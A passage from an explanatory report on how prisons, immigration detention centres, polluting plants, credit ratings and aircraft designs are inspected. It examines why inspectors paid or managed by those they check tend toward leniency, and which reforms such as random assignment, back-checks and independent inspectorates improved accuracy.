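Much earlier, in early 2004, Florida's own monitor, Jerry Blanton, had inspected Thompson Academy, which the company had just taken over, and "emphatically recommended" closing it. The company complained that he was intimidating its staff. Within a week the state had taken him off the job, and two months later it fired him. The Huffington Post's *Prisoners of Profit* found that the state's annual reviews often checked whether a facility had the required policies but not whether staff followed them. A former supervisor at another YSI facility recalled that "the paperwork was spotless" while the girls there had no toilet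 paper or underwear.

Public defenders later asked local judges to intervene at Thompson. The judges declined to become its "overseer", saying that many agencies already had that role, according to the Center for Public Integrity. But the judges did appoint an office to represent the children for a year.

These suits can stay hidden for years. In a newer Delaware case, two former counsellors sued Centurion, a prison healthcare company, in 2023, accusing it of faking treatment records and moving staff around when state officials visited. The court kept the case sealed for nearly three years while the state investigated, according to Guttman Buschner's *State-backed whistleblower suit claims neglect in Delaware prison care* (2026), a news report republished by the counsellors' lawyers. Delaware has now joined the suit. Centurion denies fraud and says the claims came too late, Spotlight Delaware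 reports.

Whistleblowers also risk their jobs. *Jury Clears Halfway House Biz In FCA Retaliation Suit* (Siegal, 2018) describes a Texas case in which a man said a CoreCivic subsidiary had fired him for reporting poor medication records. The jury rejected his claim in 2018. The Act also applies only to false bills, and at Adams County the contract allowed CoreCivic to report its payroll headcount while guards' posts stood empty.

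### What outsiders added to monitoring

At Thompson Academy and Adams County, government monitors had already found serious problems, but their superiors kept the contractors. Journalists and former employees supplied more evidence, but they mainly helped by making the problems public, which made them harder for officials to ignore. In Florida, YSI did not give up its contracts until twelve years after a guard attacked a 15-year-old at Thompson in February 2004.

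In Mississippi, outsiders found money that the state prison department had missed. The state auditor's demand to MTC covered about 12,000 shifts at one prison, but the Marshall Project, a nonprofit news organisation, calculated that the company owed as much as $7 million. In September 2023 MTC announced that it had returned $5.125 million, according to Prison Legal News' *MTC Returns $5.125 Million to Mississippi for “Ghost Workers” at Private Prisons*. The repayment came after prisoners had spent years with too few guards.

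Governments could catch some false bills sooner by analysing their own data. The Justice Department's *Prison Health Care Provider Naphcare Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* says the inspector general's search for anomalies in medical claims led to a settlement with another prison healthcare company. Mississippi's prison department could similarly have compared MTC's invoices with its shift records before paying them.

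## Who inspected the prisons, and who paid the inspectors?

When someone alleges bad conditions at a private prison or detention centre, the operator often answers that the facility passed inspection. CoreCivic cited a federal inspection to defend the medical care at its Stewart detention centre in Georgia, according to *Inside ICE's Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The strength of that defence depends on who inspected the facility, how thoroughly they looked, and what would have happened if it had failed.

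Prisons pay the American Correctional Association (ACA) to accredit them. ICE has used both a private company, the Nakamoto Group, and its own inspectors in the Office of Detention Oversight (ODO). England and Wales have a public inspectorate that visits every prison, whoever runs it.

### The accreditor that prisons pay

A prison seeking accreditation assembles files to show that it meets each of the ACA's standards. A small team of auditors visits for a few days, and then a panel of the ACA's accreditation commission votes. The prison must meet every mandatory standard and 90% of the others to pass. Accreditation lasts three years.

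In 2014 Prison Legal News reported that the ACA charged between $8,100 and $19,500 for accreditation, and that these fees had brought it more than $4.5 million in 2011, almost half its income. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of running a prison, but the ACA depends on it and can't afford to lose many customers. The ACA has no large rival for accrediting whole prisons, so a warden can't look for an easier auditor, as New York's drivers could for an emissions test. But a warden can stop applying, unless a contract or state law requires accreditation.

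Senator Elizabeth Warren investigated the American Correctional Association (ACA) and published *The Accreditation Con* in December 2020. She reported that the ACA gave facilities about three months' notice of an audit and offered them practice audits. It had accredited more than 1,200 facilities and denied accreditation to only four since 2014. A low denial rate doesn't prove that the auditors were lenient, because prisons choose when to apply and can fix problems found in a practice audit. But Warren also pointed to accredited facilities where government inspectors had found dangerous conditions.

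In 2023 the Justice Department's inspector general audited the ACA's contract, worth about $2.75 million, to accredit federal prisons. When renewing a prison's accreditation, the ACA relied on the Bureau of Prisons' internal reviews instead of evaluating the prison independently. In effect, the Bureau was paying the ACA to confirm what the Bureau had already concluded. The Bureau is a public agency, so client-paid inspection can go wrong even when the client isn't trying to make a profit.

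The ACA describes accreditation as a voluntary process that helps prisons reach professional standards. Long notice and practice audits suit that aim because they give staff time to fix problems. The standards have also been useful to purchasers such as Nashville, and GAO notes that ICE derived its first detention standards from them. But accreditation becomes a problem when a government treats it as proof that a prison is safe. In a 2004 ruling on conditions on Mississippi's death row, a federal appeals court accepted that meeting ACA standards could be relevant but called it "absurd" to let the association's judgment replace a court's.

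Critics have questioned the ACA's independence since at least 1982, when David Bazelon, a federal judge, resigned from the accreditation commission over its secrecy and its ties to the prisons it judged.

### The company that ICE hired

From 2007, ICE paid the Nakamoto Group to inspect its detention facilities, and by 2017 the company was inspecting about 100 a year. The operators neither chose nor paid Nakamoto, so it had less reason to please them than the American Correctional Association did. But the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found its work poor in *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018).

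Three to five Nakamoto inspectors usually had three days to check more than 650 items, interview 85 to 100 detainees, brief the staff and begin their report. Four inspectors working eight-hour days would have had about nine minutes for each item, even if they interviewed nobody. A fifth inspector assessed medical care with 20 checklists, each requiring 10 to 20 patient records, for a total of 200 to 400 record checks in three days.

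The inspector general's staff watched two of these inspections in 2017. Some Nakamoto inspectors looked at actual conditions, but others relied only on brief answers from facility staff or on written policies. One recorded that detainees' files contained the required identity documents without opening the files. ICE's contract called for private interviews, including with people who spoke no English, but the inspector general's staff saw short conversations, mostly in groups and in front of facility staff. Inspectors chose whom to interview by first asking who spoke English.

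Some of Nakamoto's reports were also wrong. At one facility nobody could dial a toll-free number, including the inspector general's own hotline, until the third day of the inspection. Yet a Nakamoto inspector had written on a checklist that the hotline was reachable from several housing units on the second day. An error like this is worse than a shallow inspection, because readers will think that someone checked and the facility passed. More time on site might not have prevented the error.

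In fiscal year 2016, Nakamoto and ODO inspected the same 29 facilities. Nakamoto reported 209 deficiencies and ODO found 475, even though ODO checked only 15 or 16 standards and Nakamoto checked about 40. ODO had picked the standards that most affect health, safety and rights, and these may produce more than their share of deficiencies. In ODO's inspections from 2022 to 2024, such core standards accounted for about 74% of deficiencies. If the same was true in 2016, a team that checked every standard as closely as ODO did would have found roughly 640, about three times Nakamoto's total. The two teams made separate visits and may have counted deficiencies differently, so the comparison isn't a proper back-check, but it is consistent with what the reviewers saw for themselves.

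Jennifer Nakamoto, the company's president, disputed the review before a House subcommittee in September 2019 and defended her inspectors' experience. The review puts part of the blame on ICE, which had set the impossible workload and given the company no clear procedures. ICE had also stopped checking the company's work. The reviewers found no evidence of a quality check in the previous four years, and officials admitted that they lacked "the right tools" to judge Nakamoto's performance. ICE employees knew the inspections were weak, and described them as "very, very, very difficult to fail", but the agency does not seem to have hurried to buy better ones.

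ICE accepted all the recommendations and promised to hire staff to review its contractor's inspections. Congress went further and required ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which includes ODO, to take over the official evaluations by January 2021.

### Why ICE's own inspectors found more in 2017

An ODO team had six or seven members, and each checked two or three standards in three days, while a Nakamoto inspector checked about ten. Before they arrived, ODO's inspectors read the facility's contract, complaints and any reports on detainees' deaths. At the inspections that DHS OIG reviewers watched, ODO's inspectors interviewed about 30 detainees one at a time and in private, with interpreters where necessary. The reviewers found no mismatch between what the inspectors saw and what they reported. The main weakness was that ODO inspected only about 30 facilities a year, so a fault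 could go unnoticed for three years.

About half of each ODO team consisted of contractors from a private company, Creative Corrections, and ICE paid for both ODO's and Nakamoto's inspections. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that public employees inspect better than companies do. One difference was that the branch of ICE that runs detention, and therefore needs the beds, hired Nakamoto, while ODO answered to a separate office.

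The inspections also differed in what their results could lead to. ODO didn't start grading facilities until fiscal year 2022, so in 2016 its inspectors could list 475 faults without giving any facility a failing grade that might end a contract.

The same department also used a third group of inspectors. Its civil rights office sent outside experts to more than two dozen facilities between 2017 and 2019, and they reported "negligent" medical care and "unsafe and filthy" conditions, according to OPB's *Government’s own experts found ‘barbaric’ and ‘negligent’ conditions in ICE detention* (2023). These experts may have seen worse places than Nakamoto did, because the office investigates complaints. The department almost never published their reports, which limited the harm that frank findings could do to it. The broadcaster NPR had to fight for more than three years to get the reports.

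### The two-failure rule

By law, ICE can't spend money to continue a detention contract if the facility's two most recent overall evaluations were below "adequate". This puts the inspectors in an awkward position, because a second consecutive failing grade would oblige their own agency to find somewhere else for everyone held there.

ODO took over the grading and almost never failed a facility. Its inspectors recorded 5,493 deficiencies in 477 visits from fiscal year 2022 to 2024, or more than 11 per visit, but only three of its graded inspections ended in a failure. GAO reports that one of the three facilities stopped holding detainees and the other two passed the next year, one of them with the top grade, "Superior", so none of them triggered the rule.

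POGO found that 10% of 113 facilities failed in fiscal year 2023, whereas GAO counted one failure among 78. POGO most likely found more failures because it included small jails that GAO left out. POGO also found six facilities that had failed twice in a row, and ICE was still using five of them in 2026.

All the facilities that failed between fiscal year 2022 and July 2026 were jails that ICE shared with other authorities, rather than facilities that held only ICE detainees. The shared jails may have been worse. But a failure would also cause ICE much more trouble at a centre with several hundred detainees than at a county jail where it uses only a few beds.

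### Fewer inspections and better grades

Congress directed ICE in 2019 to inspect most facilities twice a year. In 2025, after a funding bill left out this requirement, ICE cut inspections to once a year for facilities that hold only its detainees and once every two years for most others. Some small jails now inspect themselves over 30 days, and staff from ICE's Office of Detention Oversight come for one day near the end to check (Office of Professional Responsibility, *Inspection of the ERO El Paso Camp East Montana*, 2026).

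The number of published inspection reports fell by 36% in 2025, according to POGO's *ICE Inspections Plummeted as Detentions Soared in 2025* (2026). The government furloughed ODO's staff during that autumn's shutdown, while other immigration enforcement offices stayed open. By late June 2026, 15 facilities that each held 500 or more people had gone over a year without an ICE inspection, according to CBS News' *15 ICE detention facilities went without inspections for over a year*. GAO found that the average number of detainees grew by more than half over roughly the same period.

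The need for beds may have directly influenced the policy. NationofChange's *ICE slashed detention facility inspections by 36%* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Tom Homan, the president's border czar, told sheriffs in February 2025 that fewer inspections would encourage them to offer jail space.

Facilities' grades improved as inspections became rarer. By POGO's count, which runs to July 23, the share rated "Superior" rose from about 27% in fiscal year 2024 to 74% in fiscal year 2026, and no facility failed in 2026. But the share had been 70% in 2022, so the rise over the longer period was small. The average number of deficiencies per inspection is stronger evidence of a change, because it fell by nearly 70% between 2022 and 2025, and by more than half in 2025 alone.

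Part of that drop probably comes from changes to the standards, since an inspector can't record a breach of a requirement that ICE has deleted. The 2011 standards, for example, required a state laboratory to test the water every year, and the 2026 standards dropped both the yearly schedule and the state laboratory. CBS News found that deficiencies fell sharply when facilities switched to standards from the US Marshals Service. Inspectors may also have become more lenient. Deborah Fleischaker, formerly ICE's acting chief of staff, told POGO she wouldn't be surprised if ODO thought its job was "to bless most of what they see".

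The rise in deaths makes it hard to believe that conditions have improved. *ICE detention deaths jump ninefold as watchdog flags medical care* (Hanson, 2026) reports that four people died in ICE detention in fiscal year 2023 and 36 in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026. The average number of detainees rose from about 28,000 to 63,400, so the yearly death rate rose from 1.4 to about 6.2 per 10,000. The exact ratio between these rates is unreliable because the first is based on only four deaths. *Dying in Detention* (Williams, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, also found that the death rate was rising.

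Homan has said that many detainees arrive in poor health, and ICE now holds people who need dialysis. Sicker detainees could explain a rise in deaths without any decline in care. But they also make it harder for a facility to meet medical standards, so thorough inspectors should find more deficiencies, not fewer.

ICE didn't answer POGO's questions about the grades. The department told GAO in January 2026 that ODO had set performance goals for itself in April 2025. In November GAO found that ICE still hadn't determined how the new inspection schedule affected conditions.

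### Four facilities that passed

ODO inspected the Prairieland detention centre in Texas in December 2025. Leqaa Kordia, who had been held there for nine months, told POGO that fresh paint, a new water cooler and pancakes appeared in the days before the visit. She said she told the inspectors about dirty water, poor medical care and the lack of halal food. The inspectors reported no deficiencies, wrote that all 38 detainees they interviewed had "reported satisfaction", and rated the centre "Superior". LaSalle Corrections, which runs the centre, denied all the allegations. If Kordia's account is right, the inspectors softened their report by leaving out complaints they had heard. POGO had no record of the interviews to check her account against.

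At Adelanto in California, two official inspectors reached very different conclusions within about two months. The state's justice department visited in July 2025 and found that the centre had too few medical staff and failed to provide timely treatment, even in emergencies. ODO visited in September, found no deficiencies in medical care and rated the centre "Good". The state and ODO may have applied different standards, but a 39-year-old detainee, Ismael Ayala-Uribe, was ill during ODO's visit and died days later of complications from an abscess. According to the coroner's report, he had complained of fever and bleeding for three weeks. GEO Group, the operator, referred questions to ICE.

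Camp East Montana is a tent camp in El Paso that held nearly 3,000 people a day in early 2026. Inspectors from ICE's Office of Detention Oversight (ODO) recorded 49 deficiencies there in February, and the next highest count that year was 13. Of the 49, 22 concerned the use of force (Romero, 2026, *Inspectors find dozens of safety violations at largest ICE detention center*). One detainee had escaped when no guard was assigned to check the perimeter fence. The operator, Acquisition Logistics, didn't give the inspectors its staffing analysis, so they couldn't tell whether the camp had enough guards. ODO still rated the camp "acceptable/adequate".

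This was not shallow inspection, because the inspectors found a great deal and published it. The leniency was in the grade. (The count of 49 needs some care too. A single detainee with symptoms of tuberculosis seems to account for five of the deficiencies, because the camp broke five separate lines of the standards in handling that case.)

ICE replaced the operator in March. A spokesperson told the Texas Tribune that the new contract would bring better medical care, more staff and stricter oversight. So ICE could act against a contractor whose facility had passed inspection, though it was under heavy public pressure to do so.

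The fourth facility, Delaney Hall in Newark, passed in August 2025 with 12 deficiencies. When New Jersey sued GEO Group over conditions there in June 2026, Fox News reported that the inspection, by then nine months old, contradicted some of the state's claims because the centre had met 17 of 22 standards. The Department of Homeland Security called the suit frivolous and pointed out that state health officials had just inspected the kitchen. Those officials had found poor hygiene and food stored at unsafe temperatures. The New Jersey Department of Health says its inspectors were later unable to see the medical unit.

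ODO returned to Delaney Hall in September 2026 and found 22 deficiencies, according to *Newark ICE detention center passes fed inspection, despite rising 'deficiencies'* (Sundaram, 2026). Six concerned the prevention and investigation of sexual abuse, and some new arrivals had not received a medical screening within the required 12 hours. Delaney Hall passed again, with the same grade as Camp East Montana. Neither ICE nor GEO could be reached for comment.

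### The prisons inspectorate in England and Wales

Parliament created the post of chief inspector of prisons in 1982. The Crown appoints the chief inspector, who must by law inspect prisons and report to the Justice Secretary on their conditions and the treatment of prisoners. The Ministry of Justice funds the inspectorate, now called His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons. Prisons don't choose or pay their inspectors, who apply the same tests to public and private prisons.

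Inspectors arrive unannounced for nearly all full inspections and usually stay for parts of two weeks. They confidentially survey a sample of prisoners, then grade the prison from 1 (poor) to 4 (good) on safety, respect, purposeful activity and preparation for release. Staff can still clean up after the inspectors arrive, but they can't recruit nurses or train officers in a few days.

Between 2022 and 2024, ODO made at least one unannounced visit to each facility every three years. These visits usually began on a Tuesday, but ODO told the facility the Friday before. The homeland security department's inspector general gave 30 minutes' notice. By 2026, ODO was giving four weeks' notice of its on-site inspections.

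The English inspectorate can't fine or close a prison. Since November 2017, however, the chief inspector has been able to send the Justice Secretary a public letter called an urgent notification, and the Justice Secretary must publish a response within 28 days. Peter Clarke used one of these letters to report the findings on Birmingham that led the ministry to take over the prison from G4S.

Few urgent notifications have had such a dramatic result, and the improvements don't always last. Exeter, Bristol and Bedford prisons each received a second notification four or five years after the first. All three are public prisons, so the ministry had no contractor to replace.

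The inspectorate isn't fully independent of the government either. The Justice Secretary is responsible for the prisons and also recommends who should inspect them. In 2014 Chris Grayling, then Justice Secretary, told the chief inspector, Nick Hardwick, that he would have to reapply for his job. Hardwick decided not to, because he didn't think he could be independent of a minister he was asking for work.

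### What explains lenient inspection?

| | ACA | Nakamoto, 2017 | ODO, 2017 | ODO, 2026 | English inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The prison or its agency | ICE | ICE | ICE | Ministry of Justice |
| Notice | About three months | Announced | Announced | Four weeks | None, in nearly all cases |
| Time on site | A few days | Three days | Three days | Two or three days | Parts of two weeks |
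| Result of failing | No accreditation | A second failure should end funding | ODO gave no grade | A second failure should end funding | In the worst cases, a public letter and a 28-day deadline |

The best evidence on how time and staff affect inspections comes from the 29 facilities that both Nakamoto and ODO inspected. ICE paid for both inspections and both teams announced their visits, so payment and notice can't easily explain why ODO found more than twice as many faults. ODO's inspectors had far more time for each standard. They also had closer supervision, worked for a different part of ICE and gave no grade, so the comparison can't show how much each of these advantages mattered.

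ICE field staff told the inspector general that advance notice let managers change their practices temporarily to pass inspections. Kordia's account of Prairieland fits this. But ODO found many deficiencies in 2016 despite giving notice, and found 49 at Camp East Montana. Managers who get notice can probably hide dirt and bad food more easily than missing medical records. ODO made both announced and unannounced visits between 2022 and 2024, so ICE could measure the effect of notice by comparing their results.

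The record of ICE's Office of Detention Oversight (ODO) suggests that inspectors can become reluctant to fail a facility when failure automatically brings a severe penalty. ODO was known for finding faults when it gave no grades, but it passed almost every facility once its grades could end a contract. The English inspectorate fairly often issues damning reports, which do not automatically close a prison. A milder consequence that inspectors are willing to trigger may be more effective than a drastic one they avoid. It still needs a purchaser who acts on the findings, and ICE imposed only two financial penalties after inspectors and monitors recorded 14,003 deficiencies.

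ICE's inspections became rarer and its grades more lenient just as it needed many more beds, as one would expect if that need influences inspectors. But ICE also changed its standards, facilities and leadership at about the same time, so the timing can't show which change mattered. In England, the ministry is desperately short of cells and pays the inspectorate, yet the inspectorate still criticises prisons, which counts against a simple version of the claim. Its legal status may protect it, or ministers may tolerate the criticism because the inspectorate can't close prisons.

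The ACA is the only one of these inspectors paid by the prisons it judges, and it hardly ever refuses accreditation. But ODO hardly ever failed a facility either, and no operator pays it. The ACA also differs from the English inspectorate in other ways: it gives notice of its visits, relies on files and has no legal powers. We therefore can't tell from their records how much of the ACA's leniency comes from the fee. Only a comparison in which nothing but the payer changes could settle that, and researchers have run such experiments on inspectors in other fields.

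## What changes when the inspected company no longer chooses and pays its inspector?

The closest test of this question was an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed how factories got their pollution auditors. They changed more than who paid the auditors, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. But it measured how badly auditors misreported for their clients, and how much of this a regulator could stop. The evidence from credit ratings, aircraft certification and company audits is less clear, and some of it suggests that inspection can work tolerably well when the client pays.

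### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Under the original scheme, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. The High Court, which created the scheme, included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

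These safeguards barely worked. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants in the state's two largest cities that qualified for these audits. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

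- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

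At the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. The first two rows of the table cover dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The last row covers all pollutants.

| | Plant hired its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
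| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of dust readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Some auditors apparently made up a passing number without measuring anything, even at plants that would have passed easily, which is worse than softening the results of a real inspection.

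The gap between audits and back-checks under the old system probably had little to do with plants running their filters harder on audit days. Plants under both systems knew when the auditors were coming and could have done this, yet the gap nearly disappeared under the new system.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants randomly assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the difference cannot come from more honest firms joining the new system.

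The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, back-checks found an average of 191 milligrams per litre on one standard measure of organic pollution. A plant at that level could cut its pollution by 60 milligrams per litre and still be at more than four times the limit of 30.

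The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator cut off plants' water or electricity mainly for extreme violations. It had done this to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Better reports would probably have achieved less with a purchaser like ICE, which rarely penalised anyone for the faults its inspectors found.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

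### Which of the four changes mattered?

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that any of the changes would work alone. If the regulator had only introduced back-checks, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor, and auditors would still have won business by being lenient. If it had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. If it had only assigned auditors at random, the old price wouldn't have covered the cost of sampling.

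There is some evidence on two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. When the bonuses began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. After auditors had been back-checked at a plant that had hired them, their reports on such plants also became more accurate. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonuses or which auditors had recently had a back-check.

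The experiment showed that this client-paid system produced very unreliable reports and that the four changes together fixed most of the problem. It didn't isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor or who pays, so a government that copied only the central fund couldn't count on the same result.

A later paper by the same researchers, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had hired themselves. Fifteen had average readings below the back-checks, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of them. A few auditors were accurate, and accuracy seemed to raise pay. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could be chance. Plants with accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers think that cleaner plants hired reputable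 auditors to convince the regulator that they were clean. Some honest inspectors can therefore find work even when clients pay them, but the plants that pollute most will avoid hiring them.

Doubling the rate at which a regulator's own staff inspected plants raised compliance only slightly in an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The extra visits were assigned at random, whereas the regulator normally sent its staff to the plants it suspected most. The researchers estimate that those targeted visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Assigning inspectors at random stops the client from picking a lenient one, but if the sites are also chosen at random, the regulator can't use what it already knows about them.

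Another experiment, reported in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025), relied less on visits. The regulator told 318 large coal-burning plants to install continuous emissions monitors. The researchers then randomly placed 162 of them in a market where a plant needed a permit for each unit it emitted and paid a fine if it had too few. These plants emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, which were also supposed to have monitors, so the difference came from the market and its fines rather than from measurement alone.

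Gujarat adopted much of the new audit system statewide in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research network J-PAL, reports that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules required checks on the auditors' accuracy. The plants still pay, but they can no longer use the fee to reward a lenient auditor.

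India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also call for random assignment. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They require an agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't list back-checks among its duties. One clause also has auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", which seems to let some companies keep choosing their auditors. Law and Other Things' critique *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

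### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easier for investors to share ratings without paying. Borrowers also increasingly needed ratings, because many regulated investors could hold only highly rated bonds.

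For some years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during this period. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fee was higher or the borrower was weaker.

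Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that agencies became better at predicting default after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that still charged investors. One possible reason is that issuers who pay an agency share more private information with it. The early switch therefore shows that payment changed ratings, but not that it made them less accurate.

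Loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating offer a better test. In 2005 Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but one from A to A- would have raised the rate by 0.01 percentage points, adding up to $225,000 a year in interest. The rating agency does the same job in both cases, but only the second downgrade costs its client money.

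*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) compares downgrades at different points in the life of the same loan. When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the rating agency was 0.67 percentage points less likely to make it in any quarter, a fall of 26% from the usual rate. The effect was greater for the agencies' most profitable clients. The pattern also held after a crash in commodity prices that nobody could have hidden, which suggests that companies hiding bad news from the agency do not fully explain it.

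Banks seem to have understood the problem. They charged higher interest on loans where a downgrade would be costly, and they sold these loans more often and sooner. The funds that bought them demanded much less extra interest for the risk than the banks did, so the least informed investors probably lost the most.

Issuers can also inflate ratings by rating shopping, which means approaching several agencies and hiring the one that offers the best grade. This can happen even if no agency gives in to pressure. Suppose three agencies honestly estimate a bond's risk of default at 3%, 5% and 7%. If the issuer hires the most optimistic agency, investors will see only the 3% estimate. Rating shopping can't easily explain Herpfer and Maturana's result, because they looked at downgrades by agencies that the borrowers had already hired.

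More competition doesn't obviously help. Fitch, a smaller agency, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that where Fitch grew most, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. Companies rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated as safe when there was little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when there was more. Shopping is an unlikely explanation for this too, because S&P and Moody's rated almost every bond that Fitch did. An agency that expects to lose business to a rival may have less reason to protect its reputation.

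This finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth with more controls for differences between industries and found no link between that growth and higher ratings. The evidence from competition is therefore weaker than the evidence from loans, though it is consistent with results from New York emissions tests, where garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

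### Reforms to credit ratings

After many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the financial crisis of 2008, American officials tried several remedies. New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to charge up front for reviewing a security, so that they would earn something even if the issuer chose a rival. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

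Congress also considered a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The Senate voted for it, but the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not create the board.

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue the agencies over ratings that appeared in the official documents for a new security. The agencies then refused to let issuers use their ratings there, which stalled sales of securities backed by car loans and similar debts. Within days the SEC's staff said they would not enforce the requirement to include the ratings. Regulators find it hard to impose liability on inspectors when a market can't function without the inspectors' reports.

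S&P and Moody's later paid large settlements to the US government over their mortgage ratings and renewed their commitments to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that these steps weakened the link between a client's costs and its rating. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, suggests that regulatory pressure did reduce agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

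Going back to charging investors wouldn't remove bias either. Investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research suggesting that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny by the rated company's own investors can counteract this.

### Aircraft makers that certify their own work

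In the United States, a new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of the design, so the law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA and the company agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets them. The FAA makes some of the decisions itself, and for the rest, an authorised employee examines the drawings and test results and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.

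The FAA once appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. It introduced a new system in 2005, and after Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing selected the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw their work. This arrangement gives the inspected company more control than client-paid inspection does, because the company also controls the inspector's salary and career.

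Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A House of Representatives committee's investigation, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

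The committee also found that these employees failed to pass on important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The FAA's own staff decided how much training pilots would need, but they relied on false information. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them about MCAS. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and that a certification run entirely by the FAA would not necessarily have produced a safer aircraft.

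Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each authorised employee, these employees can speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence the employees' pay and chances of being laid off.

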